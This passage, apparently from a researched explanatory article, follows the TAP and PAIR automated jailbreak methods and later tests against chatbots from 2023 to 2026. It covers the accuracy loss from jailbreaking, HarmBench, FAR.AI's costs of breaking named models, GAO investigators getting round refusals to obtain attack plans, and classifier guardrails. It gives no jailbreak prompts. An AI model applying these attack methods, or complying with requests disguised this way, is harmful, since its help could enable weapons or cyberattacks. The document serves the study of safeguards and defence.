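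(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Only questions that the jailbroken model actually answered count towards the second figure.

Both PAIR and TAP greatly reduced accuracy. On the hardest competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy under TAP and more than 80% under PAIR. The losses from both were largest on easy school problems, reaching 91% under PAIR. A larger version of the model fared no better. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the loss came from the attack method, not the training to refuse. TAP and PAIR both rewrite the request, which may explain the loss. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker to change only the context and leave the question alone, but the model still had to solve it inside an invented scenario.

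Accuracy losses were smaller in a test of a commercial model's own safety training. The researchers reworded school mathematics problems to involve bombs, drugs and similar topics, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. TAP and PAIR each got answers to over 99% of them, and no jailbreak tested reduced the model's accuracy by more than 26%, which would leave an attacker with most of its ability. However, arithmetic is an imperfect stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A wrong step in a set of instructions can be harder to notice than a wrong sum, and an attacker who needs the model's help may be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

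## Reception and later tests, December 2023 to December 2026

### The announcement and the company behind it

Robust Intelligence announced TAP on 5 December 2023, the day the preprint came out, and security news sites soon reported it. Two days later, Vumetric's digest *Researchers automated jailbreaking of LLMs with other LLMs* (2023) repeated Robust Intelligence's statement that TAP could draw hundreds of harmful responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2 within minutes.

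The experiments don't support this for Llama-2, where TAP succeeded on two requests out of 50. They also didn't produce hundreds of harmful answers to a single request on GPT-4, because every run stopped at its first success. Robust Intelligence also claimed to have cut the number of queries by 30%, but its figures, from about 38 to about 29, give a cut of 24%. The 38 seems to be the misplaced GPT-3.5 Turbo figure from the early version of the paper. Using PAIR's actual mean on GPT-4, 39.6, the reduction was 27%.

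Robust Intelligence used the announcement to advertise its own filter, the AI Firewall. The case for buying it was stronger if the developers' own safety training looked weak. The networking company Cisco has since bought Robust Intelligence.

All this is a good reason to distrust the announcement, but less reason to distrust the paper. The researchers published their method, reviewers at NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the graders did not know which attack had produced each answer. Blind grading protects the comparison with PAIR from bias, though graders could still have been generous to both attacks. The paper also reports results that don't suit a sales pitch. The attack failed on Llama-2, and adding Llama Guard, a filter of the same general kind as the company's, barely helped. The company might not have minded the second result, since its own filter was a rival.

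The company's announcement did not mention that anyone had warned the developers, but the researchers wrote in the paper's "Broader Impact" statement that they had. A warning could offer only limited protection, because TAP can search for new prompts once a model has been trained to refuse the old ones.

### TAP in other researchers' hands

Within three months, independent researchers were running TAP. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to compare automated attacks under the same conditions. They had counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. TAP's inventors had reused PAIR's test set-up, so their results could be compared with PAIR's but with few others.

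Earlier papers had overlooked the length of the target's answer. With graders that looked for certain phrases, changing the length could move an attack's success rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens, while TAP's inventors had cut answers off at 150. GPT-4 is a more careful grader than a phrase search, so length may have affected TAP's results less.

Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attacks, including TAP, on 33 models and defences. They found no attack that worked well on all the models and no model that held up well against all the attacks. Within six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no link between size and resistance. Resistance differed widely between families, which the team attributed to training. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but this is evidence against the claim that more capable models are easier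 to break, and it fits the pattern in TAP's own results.

The HarmBench researchers also looked at whether complying with the requests in such tests would matter. TAP's 50 requests came from the AdvBench collection. One of the researchers picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and, after a short time on Google, found the requested material for half of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of TAP's successes would have given an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't. The same researcher also tried 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background material, and found the requested material for none of them. Attacks succeeded more often on contextual requests than on ordinary ones.

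Mazeika and colleagues also used TAP to test a defence. They fine-tuned a small open model to refuse GCG's strings while GCG kept adapting them to the model. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's. Mismatched generalization would predict this, since the model had learned to refuse one kind of attack and that training only partly carried over to others. The defence may also have made the model worse at ordinary conversation, since it scored 6.0 on a test where a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5.

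TAP outperformed PAIR in the original tests, but *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test built around US criminal law, found the reverse on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR's average harmfulness scores were nearly 4.5 on both models, on a scale where 1 is a refusal. TAP did only moderately well on Llama-3.1-8B, and its scores on Gemma-2B stayed close to the baseline for most types of crime. The evaluator may explain the difference, since a poor one had sharply reduced TAP's success in the original tests. TAP's advantage over PAIR seems to depend on how researchers set it up.

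### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that ranks leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which they define as reusable recipes that get detailed, relevant answers to at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

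The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tried each combination on eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. If a combination worked on half of the eight requests in a field, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72.

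| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the red-teamer's combinations worked. The estimated cost on Grok fell to $24 for an attacker who wanted help only with cyberattacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project. The preceding Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

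The $14,000 is a lower bound, and it depends on how long FAR.AI searched. A run of 1,000 failures shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations would work. The true price could be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The grading was stricter than in TAP's tests. An answer counted only if it was compliant and relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details listed for that request. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the automated graders accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers had re-examined only the cases where people and graders disagreed, which can only have made the graders look better. Even so, the graders probably undercounted jailbreaks, whereas GPT-4 had overcounted them in TAP's tests.

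In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues excluded every method that adapts its prompts to the target's answers, as TAP does, because running such a search for each of thousands of combinations would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most resistant models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how an updated TAP would do. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by someone who worked on FAR.AI's tests, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

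FAR.AI is much more optimistic about repairs than Robust Intelligence, which saw no obvious fix in 2023. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence, and that other developers already use those defences. The results support this for fixed recipes, since two companies' models withstood all 1,500, but it may not be true of attacks that keep adapting.

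FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", a loss of accuracy in jailbroken models. Timm and colleagues point to newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, developers can't rely on a jailbroken model giving bad advice.

### What separate classifiers add

The developers of the two models that resisted the attacks have spent more than a year adding layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit this work for the strongest results on their leaderboard. Their inference is reasonable, but they tested each product as a whole and could not separate the classifiers' contribution from that of better safety training.

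A classifier of this kind is a guardrail. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is and isn't acceptable. It describes the ones around Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

Classifiers help because they don't have to follow the user's instructions, a requirement that many jailbreaks exploit in chatbots. If a classifier checks the answer as well as the prompt, disguising the request may not work, because the dangerous material still has to appear in the answer. Some classifiers also monitor the model's reasoning or internal activity, which may reveal a harmful answer before the user sees any of it.

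A classifier that screens answers also makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose a model complies with 3% of an attacker's prompts, a classifier misses 3% of the harmful answers, and their mistakes are independent. Then a prompt gets past both 0.09% of the time, and the classifier lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from about 95% to about 9%.

Real mistakes are not that independent. A prompt that makes a request look innocent to the model may also make it look innocent to the classifier, and a weak classifier such as Llama Guard may miss far more than 3%. Timm and colleagues warn that text-only filters are often easy to get around, and recommend them as one layer among several.

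Classifiers also protect only models that the developer runs on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier out. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, follows the same logic in the safety index it introduces in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open models without any added safety filter, as a determined attacker would use them.

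### What people got out of ordinary chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, reached a gloomier result than FAR.AI. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO staff tried in spring 2026 to get Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. All four gave information, two for a mass-casualty bombing and two for attacks on the electrical grid. In every case the investigators ran into safeguards, such as refusals or a suspended account, and got around them with common techniques. Each attempt took less than 12 hours.

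Unlike TAP's inventors, GAO checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the information was good enough to act on. It has not disclosed which chatbot produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the chatbots.

The companies accepted that people can extract dangerous information from their products but disputed parts of the report, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). They pointed out that GAO had no control group that tried to make the same plans with only a search engine, and said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests in May. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid US account, which it treats as lower risk. The complaint about the control group is fair, because GAO established that the plans were workable but not how much the chatbots had contributed.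 But it doesn't undermine the finding that the safeguards failed. One company's system locked GAO's account only after the chatbot had provided the information.

FAR.AI's zeros and GAO's four successes out of four can both be right. GAO finished its tests before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 Sol. A physical attack on a substation also falls outside the fields FAR.AI tested. GAO needed only one plan from each chatbot, and its investigators had hours to work on it. FAR.AI used only scripted prompts and required a recipe that worked on most of 72 requests.

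The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, a Canadian study from the same months, tested four consumer chatbots in long conversations about the kinds of harm that Canada's online safety law covers. About one in three attacks ended with harmful content, but results differed widely between products. On one request made to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell somewhere in between.

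### The newest models

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests with cash prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In reports from November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% on its GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

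TAP needed about 32 prompts for each success on GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly 3% per prompt. Comparing that rate with Astra's 1.4% doesn't show that models have hardly improved, because the attacks and the requests differ. TAP's prompts came from a small open model, while Gray Swan draws its attacks from contests in which thousands of people compete to find ones that work. AdvBench covers a broad mix of harms, some of them mild, while chemical and biological weapons are among the subjects that developers guard most closely. TAP's 90% on GPT-4 counts any success in a whole search, so comparing it with Astra's 1.4% doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved either.

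Gray Swan's latest contest, in the second half of November, shows how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those broke a model. If every message had had the same independent chance, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of breaking a model. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200, yet only 26% of them succeeded. Many probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must have mattered a great deal too. The success rate per attempt also differed between models, at 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

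FAR.AI's prices can't be converted into results for TAP either. TAP's inventors spent under $3 per request, so running a fresh search for each of FAR.AI's 72 requests in one field would have cost them less than $216. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the price of a recipe that an attacker can reuse on untested requests. GAO's result is a single yes or no for each product. None of these results is a success rate for TAP on a current model.

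Some of the newer tests fill gaps in TAP's tests, which included no harmless requests. The Artificial Analysis index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. One of the index's five parts tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used. The company plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

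A success rate also counts all jailbreaks equally, which became a practical problem in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a reported cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. AI Frontiers describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow, but there was no agreed way to say how serious it was.

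Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale when it brought the model back. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, proposed a scale based on the system security engineers use to score software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. TAP's jailbreaks would probably have scored low on breadth, because TAP wrote each one for a single request. They would have scored higher on ease of use, because a program wrote them.
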